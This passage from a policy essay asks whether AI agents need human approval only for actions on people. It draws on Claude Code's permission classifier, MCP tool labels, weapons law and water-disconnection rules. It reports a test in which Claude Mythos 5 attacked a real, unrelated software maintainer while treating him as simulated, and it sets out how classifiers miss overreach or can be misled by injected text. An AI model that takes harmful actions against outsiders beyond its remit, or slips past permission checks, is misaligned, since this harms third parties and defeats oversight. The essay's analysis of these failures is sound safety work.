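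Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, drew on evidence of this kind in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the requirement then does harm because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and moves the blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who signed off. In 2024 Green and Wagner similarly warned, in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's summary, against human intervention becoming a "band-aid" on a broken process. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before putting the system into use.

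This is a serious problem for the people/things rule, but it doesn't follow that machines should decide alone. Green argues that a reviewer can't make a bad system acceptable, so an agency that can't find a workable form of review may have to give up the algorithm. The people/things rule has no such requirement, so an AI agent can recommend anything about anyone as long as a human approves it.

### Ten reviewers at the water company

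The value of review depends largely on staffing. Suppose the water company's agent proposes 200 disconnections a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, enough time to read the payment history, check for illness in the household and phone the customer. After breaks, meetings and training, each reviewer has 300 minutes a day for this work, so the company needs 200 × 15 / 300 = 10 reviewers.

The company then broadens the rule to send reviewers every late fee, record merge and refused payment plan as well, which makes 2,000 cases a day. Later it applies the effect test with almost no threshold, so anything that changes a customer's bill or supply needs approval, and the number rises to 20,000.

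| Cases per day | Reviewers needed at 15 minutes each | Time per case with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 15 minutes |
| 2,000 | 100 | 90 seconds |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 9 seconds |

Few companies would hire 990 more people, so the last column is the realistic one. With 20,000 cases a day, each case gets less time than a traveller gets at the EU's border.

A broader rule can therefore protect fewer people. In a hypothetical example, 10 of the 200 daily disconnections are mistakes, and reviewers with 15 minutes per case catch eight of them. The broader rule adds 1,800 cases containing 18 mistakes, most of them minor, and leaves reviewers 90 seconds for each of the 2,000 cases. If they catch only a tenth of all mistakes, they find about three of the 28 and save one of the ten households from being wrongly cut off. The broader rule catches fewer mistakes in total whenever the catch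 rate falls below about 29%, since 29% of 28 is roughly eight.

Each needless stop wastes money and, worse, takes time from somebody who needs it. This is a strong reason to set a high threshold for effects on people, or to prefer the target test, even though both allow some harmful actions.

The company could save time by letting the agent mark some cases as easy and giving reviewers a minute for each of those. Most arrears cases probably are easy. But the agent would then decide which households get a human's attention, and it would mark a case as easy if it didn't recognise the household's unusual problem. Reviewers would have to spend the full 15 minutes on a random sample of the cases marked easy to find out how often this happens.

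How cases are presented to the reviewer also matters. To disconnect a household, the agent might make separate tool calls to look up the account, send a final letter, close the valve and update the record. If the reviewer has to approve each call separately, they are never asked whether the family should lose its water. A single request that includes the debt, the household's replies and the reason for disconnecting would be much better. It would work more like the plans that Claude Code users often reject. But each request must cover only one household. A request to approve all of today's 200 disconnections is quick to answer but gives the reviewer no information about any of them.

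### Designing better review

Defenders of the rule can reply that all this evidence concerns badly designed review. Nobody concludes from a sleepy lifeguard that swimming pools don't need lifeguards. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests several improvements:

- **Decide first.** The reviewer reaches a view on some cases before seeing the algorithm's output, and the organisation compares the two.
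- **Planted errors.** The organisation deliberately inserts misleading data or wrong recommendations and checks whether reviewers notice.
- **Unflagged cases.** Reviewers also receive random cases that the algorithm did not select, so they can't assume that everyone in front of them is a suspect.
- **Override rates.** The organisation tracks how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendation, as a starting point for further investigation.

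If reviewers decide before they see a risk score, the score can't influence that decision. But if they do this for every case, they do as much work as they would without a machine, and the company loses most of the savings it hoped for. Deciding first makes more sense for a small number of serious decisions, which is another reason to keep that number small.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If an agent is right in 99% of cases, a perfect reviewer would override it 1% of the time, but so would an inattentive reviewer who rejected one case in a hundred at random. Wagner's condition that reviewers should disagree regularly would also count against a very accurate system, because good reviewers would rarely need to override it. A company could respond by setting a quota for disagreement, and some households would then be cut off or spared to meet it.

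Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, and it produced a clear number. The water company could insert a few false disconnections each week for households that have already paid, with a safeguard so that no valve closes, and count how many its reviewers stop. A regulator could require a minimum catch rate before it accepts that a human is deciding. Such a requirement would provide some of the evidence Green asks for, and it would be harder to satisfy with paperwork than California's definition. The company would have to use the results carefully, since the Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm.

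The Dutch document is guidance, not a trial, so it doesn't show how much any of these measures would help. Planted errors also test only whether a reviewer notices a wrong fact, not how well they judge a case where nobody can mark the answer right or wrong, such as the family that owes the money and has a newborn baby.

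## How AI agent permission systems sort actions

Permission systems approve or block most tool calls without human review, so their criteria matter as much as how well people judge the few calls they review. Current systems mainly check whether an action is destructive, hard to undo or outside what the user wanted, and rarely check whether it affects a person.

### How Claude Code handles a tool call

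Anthropic documents Claude Code in unusual detail. On its individual and team plans, sessions now start in auto mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which the program then handles each call:

1. The program checks the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. If one matches, that usually settles the matter.
2. Otherwise, it approves calls that only read, and edits to files in the folder where the agent is working.
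3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the call.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets a notice and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the program goes back to asking the user.

Local edits can skip the classifier because developers usually keep a history of their files and can review the changes. When auto mode starts, the program also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, because otherwise the riskiest commands would bypass the classifier. If the agent is running unattended, nobody can answer a prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues without it.

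Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks only the calls the first flagged. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the full system also let through 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

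The user's agreement can override most of the default blocks. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic also allows blocks that no request can override, though the only built-in one concerns sending data out of the user's environment.

The classifier checks whether the person giving the instructions has consented, but not whether anyone else affected by the action has. If a water company employee types "close the valve for 14 Mill Lane", that instruction counts as sufficient consent. In a sense a human has then decided, as the people/things rule requires, but the employee may never have opened the household's file.

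### What the default list blocks

Anthropic publishes the list of actions that the classifier blocks unless the user has asked for them or changed the settings. It has about 45 entries, most of which have one of five reasons behind them:

| Reason for blocking | Examples |
|---|---|
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, force-pushing |
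| Destructive or disruptive | Production deploys (releasing code to the live product), changes to shared infrastructure, removing machines from a cluster |
| Outside the trusted environment | Running code downloaded from the internet, pushing code to another organisation's repository |
| Beyond what the user asked | Deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, changing other users' jobs |
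| Exposing secrets | Sending sensitive data to outside services, printing a working password, publishing personal data |

Many entries fit more than one row. For example, deleting a colleague's only copy of a file is irreversible, destructive and probably not what the user wanted. A few entries fit none, such as turning off a security test, which destroys and reveals nothing but makes later mistakes harder to catch.

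Nearly all of these actions are on things. The people/things rule would let an agent empty a company's cloud storage or release untested code to the live product without asking anyone. Claude Code's defaults are far stricter about actions on things, and they contradict the assumption that no such action is serious enough to require human approval.

People appear in only a handful of entries, mostly as the owners of something. One entry covers commands on a shared computing cluster that would affect other users' jobs as well as the intended one. Another stops the agent from putting live personal data, such as a customer's email address, into a public description of a code change unless the user has named both the data and the recipient. A third covers messages to other people, but only if they contain sensitive details that the user hasn't approved for that recipient. This protects the information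 more than the recipient. A message telling a customer that their water will be shut off on Monday contains no sensitive details, so this entry wouldn't stop it.

Anthropic calls one group of rules "bypass review or affect others". The others are mainly colleagues whose shared resources the agent might change, so this is a test of whether an action affects people, but it covers a very narrow group of them.

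These priorities are sensible for a coding agent. The accidents in Anthropic's internal log include an agent that deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. Neither agent directed its action at a person. An agent that mainly deals with customers needs different defaults, because these protect a company's servers well but give its customers little protection.

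Some users add their own rules about actions that affect people. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes how Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at another company, Nuro, turns auto mode off when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and checks each review before it goes out. Both are versions of the target test, and they work because an email tool plainly sends messages to people. But Magnussen's rule would hold a thank-you note for approval and wouldn't cover an agent that closes someone's account without messaging them.

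### Confirmations and tool labels

OpenAI's agents have relied more on asking the user. OpenAI says that ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and fills in forms, asks for confirmation of "high-impact actions", refuses some tasks and has a "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise it on certain sites. When the agent launched in 2025, ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported that users had to actively supervise it when it sent an email and that it would refuse to make a bank transfer. According to the software vendor Spur, OpenAI has since replaced agent mode with ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026, which asks before it makes a booking or payment.

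Purchases, bookings and transfers mainly put the user's own money at risk. Emails reach other people, but a rule that covers all emails doesn't separate the serious ones from the rest. A landlord whose agent follows such a rule could get the same kind of prompt for an eviction notice as for a lunch invitation. The prompt wouldn't mention the tenant's interests, so they would be considered only if the landlord thought of them.

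The Model Context Protocol instead has the maker of a tool describe it in advance, using four labels. If a tool has no labels, programs that follow the protocol should assume that it changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A program might run a read-only tool without asking but show a warning before a destructive one. Vaughan (2026) explains in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses the labels in this way to decide when to ask for approval.

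Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol are only hints, and a dishonest tool can carry a read-only label and delete files anyway. The protocol's makers therefore advise programs to treat labels from untrusted sources as information only and to rely on firmer controls for safety. A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can use. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe on its own, but less so if the agent can also read hostile web pages and send messages.

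The label "destructive" also fails to cover some actions that harm people. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and recommends that toolmakers mark additive tools as not destructive. But adding something to a record can seriously harm a person. A tool that adds "suspected fraud" to a customer's file deletes nothing, so its maker could correctly label it non-destructive, even though the customer may be refused credit for years as a result.

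The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends, in its section on tools, that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call. This recommendation applies equally to actions on people and on things, and a program can ignore it while still following the protocol.

### Usage policies

AI developers put their rules about people in their terms of use. OpenAI, for example, requires human review of high-stakes decisions on matters such as credit, employment and housing. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review such decisions before they became final, but only when the model's output went to consumers.

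The same company can sort actions in two ways. OpenAI's agent asked before spending the user's money, while OpenAI's contract requires customers to put a human in charge of deciding who gets a flat. One reason is that a contract can refer to the purpose of a whole system. An employer knows it is using a model to screen applicants, and its lawyers can read a policy on hiring. The permission system may receive only a request to set field 12 of record 88213 to "closed", with no indication of what the change is for.

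However, a contract can't by itself stop a customer from letting a model reject tenants unsupervised. OpenAI can withdraw its service from a customer that does this, but only after finding out. A customer can also comply nominally by hiring someone to approve every rejection. The policy is best understood as an instruction to the customer to build a check, without an explanation of how to build it.

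### Why the tool call is not enough

A tool call specifies a file, an address or a valve, but rarely identifies the people who depend on it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job might have belonged to somebody else, but the command would have looked much the same if the job had been the user's own.

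Rules that match the text of a command have the same limitation, and an agent can also bypass them by accident. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands starting with "git push", which uploads code, won't match if the agent puts an option between the two words. A rule about one household's valve could similarly fail if the agent closed that valve with a command for a whole group of valves.

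A classifier that reads plain language should do better, and companies can already write rules for Claude Code's classifier this way. The water company could write "never cut off a home without approval". But the classifier would still have to work out that valve 4471 serves a home, and Anthropic deliberately shows it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the results of those calls. If the agent looks up the account and finds a note about home dialysis, the classifier won't see the note.

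Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input because they may include text from a web page, where a stranger could write instructions to mislead the classifier. It also removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. These choices make the classifier harder to fool but give it less information about who will be affected. That hardly matters for a check on force-pushes, since the danger is in the command, but a check for effects on people often depends entirely on the missing information.

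### What an enforceable check would need

To enforce the people/things rule, the water company would have to give the permission system information that tool calls lack. It could start by labelling each database table to show whether it describes people and whether anyone uses it to make decisions about them, and by listing the homes each valve serves. The company can probably compile that list from its network map and customer addresses.

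The company would also label its tools. The Model Context Protocol lets toolmakers add their own labels, so the company could create one for tools that change someone's supply, bill or record. Ordinary programs would ignore a label they don't recognise, so the company would have to write the software that acts on it. A label also stays the same each time the agent uses the tool, even though the agent might close a valve because of a burst or because a customer is in arrears. The company could solve this by replacing its valve tool with two. The tool for bursts would work only on street valves and only if sensors had reported a leak, and the tool for arrears would always wait for a human.

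A permission system that restricts agents by whether their actions affect people would need a field on every tool call for the people affected, with three possible values: nobody, a list of people, or unknown. Ordinary software should fill this in from the company's records. If the agent filled it in, the check would be only as reliable as the judgement it is meant to check.

Finally, the company needs a default for calls marked "unknown", and the cautious choice is to hold them for a human. Claude Code does something similar with files. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name comes from an earlier result that the classifier can't access, the classifier blocks the deletion until the user names the folder or the agent writes the name out. Unknown people are harder to handle because there may be no name to write out. If half of all calls come back as unknown, reviewers will soon have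 nine seconds to check each one.

Three of the company's actions show how this would work.

Restarting the telemetry server, action (a), is easy to classify. According to its label, the server holds sensor readings and no customer's supply depends on it, so the field comes back as "nobody" and the agent goes ahead. But this relies on the label being up to date. If someone later connects the server to an alarm for low pressure at a dialysis patient's home, they have to remember to change the label.

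When the agent wants to delete old meter readings, action (e), the field lists everyone whose readings would be deleted. Suppose there are 50,000 readings, and 80 belong to customers who are disputing a bill. The check should hold those 80 and look at the rest separately, since holding the whole batch would be pointless. But some of the other customers may dispute a bill next month, and no lookup can identify them now. The best solution is for a human to decide once, in advance, how long customers can reasonably need their readings, and for the agent to delete only older ones, so that nobody has to approve 50,000 deletions.

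Merging two customer records, action (f), is the hardest because the company doesn't know how many people it affects. The software can compare another detail, such as the date of birth. If the dates differ, as they would for the father and son, it should refuse the merge. If the names, addresses and dates all match, the records almost certainly belong to one person, and the agent can merge them. If a date is missing, the answer is "unknown" and a member of staff has to review the records. The check handles this action better than either test did on its own, but only because the company happened to collect dates of birth.

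The check could also use what the agent has done earlier in the session. Security engineers have proposed that once an agent has read untrusted text, the permission system should require approval for anything that could send data out. Similarly, once the water company's agent has opened the list of customers in arrears, every valve closure in that session could need approval, even if the request looks like a routine repair. An agent that handles both unpaid bills and burst pipes would then have to wait for approval during emergencies, so the company should give the two jobs to separate agents.

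This is a lot of work for one rule, and mistakes in the labels would cause mistakes in the check. But the company ought to have much of this information anyway, such as which homes a utility's valve serves.

### Can the model apply the rule itself?

Telling the agent to stop and ask whenever an action affects a person would be much simpler. Language models can often work out who depends on a valve or a file, and the agent, unlike the classifier, has read the customer's record. But the agent may still not stop and ask, even when it has worked out that someone is affected.

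In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real person, the maintainer of a software project unrelated to the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so an obvious explanation is that it didn't know they were real.

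Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the situation with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With about four of these, the model usually answered, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. When it just went on with the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. Explicitly telling it not to attack worked much better, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

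The model could identify the person and the harm, but this made no measurable difference to what it did. That is evidence against any version of the people/things rule that relies on the agent's own judgement. A specific prohibition, such as "don't close valves to homes", may therefore work better than a general instruction to take care over people. However, the evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises in which the model pursued a difficult goal over a long period, and an agent doing routine billing might behave better.

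The gap between answers and actions is also a reason to put the question to a separate model that has no task to finish. Claude Code's classifier does roughly this, though with different questions. A separate model still needs reliable facts, and a record of who lives at an address is better evidence than a model's guess. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking otherwise. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

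Newer Anthropic models did much better. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attempted the most serious step against an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

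By contrast, the rate of such attempts rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as made up in 89% of runs, and it may act differently when it treats them as real. Even so, a company that relies on the model to apply the rule would have to retest it with every new version.

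## Autonomous weapons that may attack objects but not people

Military engineers, lawyers and diplomats have argued since 2006 about a version of the people/things rule: whether autonomous weapons may attack objects but never people. An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons already exist, and they don't have to use AI.

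### Machines target machines

In 2006 the US military kept a human operator in charge of firing each armed robot, to avoid killing someone by accident. This made large numbers of robots too expensive, because every robot needed its own operator. John Canning, a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed a solution in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*: "Let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". Robots would find and destroy enemy weapons on their own. They would need a human operator's permission to attack a person, as The Register (2007) explained.

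Canning also wanted the robots to carry non-lethal devices that would drive enemy soldiers away from their weapons before the robots destroyed the weapons, so that a soldier could survive by abandoning his rifle.

The law of war didn't require this restriction. Canning quoted a US Air Force lawyer who said that in many situations there was no legal difference between targeting a gunman and targeting the gun. Canning hoped the restriction would overcome political objections to robots that fire without an operator.

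Canning argued that the US already had weapons that attacked "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". One was Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Another was CAPTOR, a sea mine that listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them. Canning wrote that people might still die, but only as a secondary consequence.

Allowing autonomous weapons to attack objects but not people is the target test in its purest form, and critics saw the weakness at once. *Robot Rules of War* (2007), a Military.com article, explained that a robot that spots an insurgent with an AK-47 could destroy the rifle, and that if the insurgent died too, the death would count as collateral damage. But most shots that destroy a rifle in someone's hands will also hit the person holding it. Canning's own examples have a similar problem. A missile destroyed by Phalanx has nobody on board,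 but a torpedo that sinks a submarine may kill a hundred people.

### The Pentagon's directive

The US Defense Department adopted a more cautious version in November 2012, in Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". Senior officials must approve most types of autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

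One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against attacks too fast or too numerous for a manual response. These systems may not select humans as targets. Another covers non-lethal measures, such as electronic jamming, used only against materiel (equipment). A January 2023 revision explicitly limited the defensive exemption to materiel targets and added a similar one for systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

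The directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials review and approve them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The distinction between people and things therefore determines how closely officials examine a design, not who decides on each strike. A water company could similarly require its directors to approve any new tool that acts on customers and let engineers approve the rest.

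### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and visits those caught up in it, has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. It (ICRC, 2026) doesn't want to ban all of them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper dated December 2025, would prohibit two kinds: weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would allow the rest within limits:

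- They may attack only objects that are military objectives by nature.
- They may operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and for a limited number of attacks.
- They may operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A human must be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise they must be able to destroy or disable themselves.

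An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Tanks, warships and military radars usually qualify by their nature. Other objects qualify only because of their location, purpose or use. Examples include a hill, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross, and a hotel where soldiers are staying.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes treaty wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that sets off an attack, such as the shape and heat of a particular type of tank.

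This is a better target test than Canning's because it covers what triggers the attack as well as what the weapon is aimed at. A sensor that searches for rifles will mostly react to people carrying them, so the ban would probably cover Canning's robot.

| Target | Who is likely to die | Canning's proposal | Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Usually nobody | Machine alone | Machine alone, within the limits |
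| Warship | Its crew | Machine alone | Machine alone, within the limits |
| Civilian bus carrying soldiers | The passengers | Unclear, since a bus is a military target here but not a weapon | Human |
| Rifle in a soldier's hands | The soldier | Machine alone | Human, if the sensor in effect detects people |
| Soldier | The soldier | Human | Human |

The Red Cross position is close to what armed forces already do. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time.

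But the ICRC reports that these constraints are loosening. Armed forces are adding AI to targeting, developing swarms, and widening the range of targets and situations. Its examples include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes activists as saying that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely.

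### Why treat people differently?

The ICRC's main legal argument is that a person's status can change in seconds. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to defend themselves. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender can look much like one about to raise it and fire. States even disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among those that treat it as surrender, and Canada and the US among those that treat it as a request to talk.

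A civilian's legal protection from attack also depends on motive, even when the movements are the same. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps that protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts.

These problems get worse because whoever activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. This is feasible for a weapon that waits a few hours for a particular type of enemy submarine, since the submarine will still be a military vessel when the weapon finds it. It is much less feasible for a weapon that waits for soldiers, because some of them may be wounded or surrendering by then.

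This is a strong argument, but it depends on how stable a target's status is. People's status is the least stable, and the argument also excludes objects whose status can change, such as the bus and the hotel.

The dignity argument is about people as such. A weapon that attacks when heat, shape and movement match a profile reduces a person to sensor data, which is close to what Dürig's object formula condemns. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign coalition, calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and says states have failed to address this "critical ethical and legal issue". Article 36, a British organisation that works on the harm weapons cause, also lists them as a major gap in the UN draft. Its *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* raises the danger of discrimination. For instance, a man on crutches might match the profile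 of a man carrying a rifle.

One objection to the dignity argument is that armies have long killed people without seeing them. An artillery crew may fire at a position ten miles away without knowing who is there. The best reply is that someone still chose to shell that position at that moment, and could have chosen otherwise. This difference is real, but it probably matters little to the people being shelled.

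The ICRC adds that weapons built to target people wouldn't stay on the battlefield. Armed groups might acquire or modify them, and police might use them even though human rights law allows officers to use force only when absolutely necessary.

### The landmine precedent

Weapons law has distinguished between people and objects before. States have banned lasers designed to blind people and prohibited shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body, but they allow lasers and explosives that destroy equipment. The closest precedent is the landmine, which the ICRC considers a rudimentary autonomous weapon because its victim sets it off.

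In 1980, states agreed on rules to limit the harm from mines, and in 1996 they strengthened those rules by requiring fencing and monitoring and limiting how long some mines can stay active. Most states decided that this wasn't enough for mines triggered by a person and banned those in 1997, but mines designed for vehicles remain legal.

Canning used the same example but thought the essential problem with anti-personnel mines was that they stay lethal for decades. If so, a mine that reliably switched itself off after a week would be much less objectionable, and a time limit might do more good than a ban on targeting people. The two explanations are compatible, since a mine that can't tell a child from a soldier does more harm the longer it lasts.

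The precedent also shows that a ban can weaken when states feel threatened. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave the mine ban treaty.

### People inside the target

The most obvious objection to the Red Cross position is that many military objects have people in them. Under its rules, an autonomous weapon could destroy a tank and kill the four soldiers inside, but couldn't shoot a soldier standing next to it.

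Dignity doesn't explain well why an autonomous weapon may attack a crewed tank but not a person. A weapon that collects no data about the crew doesn't reduce them to data, but it kills them without taking any account of them, which is hardly more respectful. The argument from stable status does better, because a tank remains a military object whoever is driving it, but the crew's status can change. If a first strike stops the tank and leaves everyone inside unconscious, the law may protect them from a second strike, but the tank will still match the weapon's target profile.

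Misidentifying an object can also kill the people in it. The Patriot air defence system, another of Canning's examples of a weapon that targets things, shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003 after misclassifying it as an enemy missile. Both crew members died. Human operators were supervising the system but had only about a minute to decide.

Limiting weapons to attacking objects therefore doesn't keep people safe by itself. This can be acceptable under the law of war because enemy crews are lawful targets in most circumstances, so the rule doesn't have to prevent them from being killed along with their ship.

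An object's role can also change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. Destroying it then would be unlawful, even though the target was always an object. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature mostly solves this, but it also rules out many lawful attacks. A commander who wanted to stop the bus while soldiers were on it would have to use a weapon that a human directs.

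### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Some governments see no need for new rules, because the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, whatever the weapon. The ICRC agrees that existing law rules out many uses of autonomous weapons. But it points out that states disagree about which ones, so a treaty would at least make the limits clear to developers and commanders.

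Others argue that machines could protect people better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot can wait until it is sure before it shoots, because it feels no fear or anger and doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life. Soldiers sometimes kill prisoners, and they make mistakes when tired. There is little evidence either way, because armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects, and a good record against missiles is a poor guide to how well a weapon would recognise surrender.

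Better AI may not solve this problem either. The ICRC's examples involve a weapon that compares sensor readings with a fixed profile. A more advanced system might well recognize raised hands as a sign of surrender, but it would probably rely on machine learning, whose workings are hard to explain and may change during use. That could make it harder for a commander to know in advance what the weapon will do, so the ICRC's other prohibition, on unpredictable weapons, could apply.

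### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In December 2025 the working draft of the convention's expert group included part of the ICRC's position. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) said that states should limit the weapons to a defined perimeter and restrict their use to "military objects", but it did not ban targeting people. By July 2026 the draft no longer restricted targets to military objects, and in August the ICRC asked states to add both that restriction and a ban on targeting people.

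The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes that weakened the text, which lost its references to ethics, predictability, reliability and explainability. The missing reference to predictability matters most here, because predictability is the strongest reason for treating people and objects differently. According to a UN transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

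Brazil and six other countries wanted November's review conference to launch treaty negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. At the end of 2026, no treaty apart from the ban on anti-personnel mines specifically stops autonomous weapons from targeting people.

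### What a water company could borrow

The debate began with a simple test of whether a weapon targets objects or people. Even the organisation that most wants to keep machines from targeting people considers that test insufficient, and some of the limits it would add could work for AI agents.

The most useful limits are on time, area and number, because software can enforce them without predicting who will be affected. A water company could let its agent close street valves in only one district, at most three at a time, for up to two hours. The valves would then reopen unless an engineer objected. If each valve serves sixty households, the company would know in advance that a mistake could cut off at most 180 at a time, even if it didn't know which ones.

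The ICRC's wording about triggers also supports giving the agent one tool for closing valves after a burst and another for closing them over arrears, since a drop in pressure triggers the first kind of closure and a fact about a household triggers the second. This works if the company controls which data can start each process. If an agent reads the sensors, the accounts and the customers' emails together, there may be no single trigger to check.

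The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to places where no civilians are present, which amounts to a very strict effect test. This limit does the most to protect bystanders in war, but it is also the hardest to copy in civilian settings. A navy can often find an empty stretch of sea, whereas a water company can't avoid affecting people because its pipes run to their homes.

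## Actions on things that reach people

Most things that an AI agent might control affect people. For example, a valve may supply somebody's kitchen tap, and a database entry may be the only proof that somebody has paid. The hard cases for a rule that allows agents more autonomy over things than over people are therefore actions that directly affect only a thing but have consequences for people.

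### One valve, two legal acts

In England and Wales, a water company's agent can lawfully close the stop valve outside a family's home to repair a burst pipe, but closing it because the family owes £340 is a criminal offence. Thames Water's code of practice for disconnecting business customers describes a temporary disconnection as shutting this same outside valve. The agent would make the same tool call for the repair and the debt, and the family would lose its water either way.

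The *Water Industry Act 1991* allows a water company to cut off or reduce a supply when that is reasonable for carrying out necessary works. The company must give reasonable notice first, except in an emergency or when the reduction is immaterial. It must finish the work with reasonable speed, and it can't leave a home without water for more than 24 hours unless it provides an emergency supply nearby. A customer who loses money because the company broke these duties can sue.

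Separate rules apply to disconnection for debt. The company must give the occupier seven days' notice, and if the occupier disputes the bill within that time, the company normally cannot cut off the water until it has an enforceable court judgment. These rules now matter mainly to businesses, because the *Water Industry Act 1999* removed the power to disconnect homes, schools, hospitals and several other kinds of premises for non-payment.

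Under the people/things rule, a human would have to approve closing the valve because the family is in debt. Requiring approval is too weak here, because the human can lawfully only refuse. If a tired clerk approves the closure, the company still commits the offence. The permission system should deny the request outright, so the rule needs a third category for actions that neither an agent nor an employee may take.

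A bakery in arrears is different, because the company may disconnect it and somebody has to decide whether to. Suppose the bakery shares its pipe with a florist who has paid every bill. The 1991 Act allows the company to cut off the florist too only if the same person occupies both shops. Parliament evidently saw that disconnecting one customer can hurt another. Its rule depends on a fact the company can look up, which is much easier to build into software than a forecast of who will suffer.

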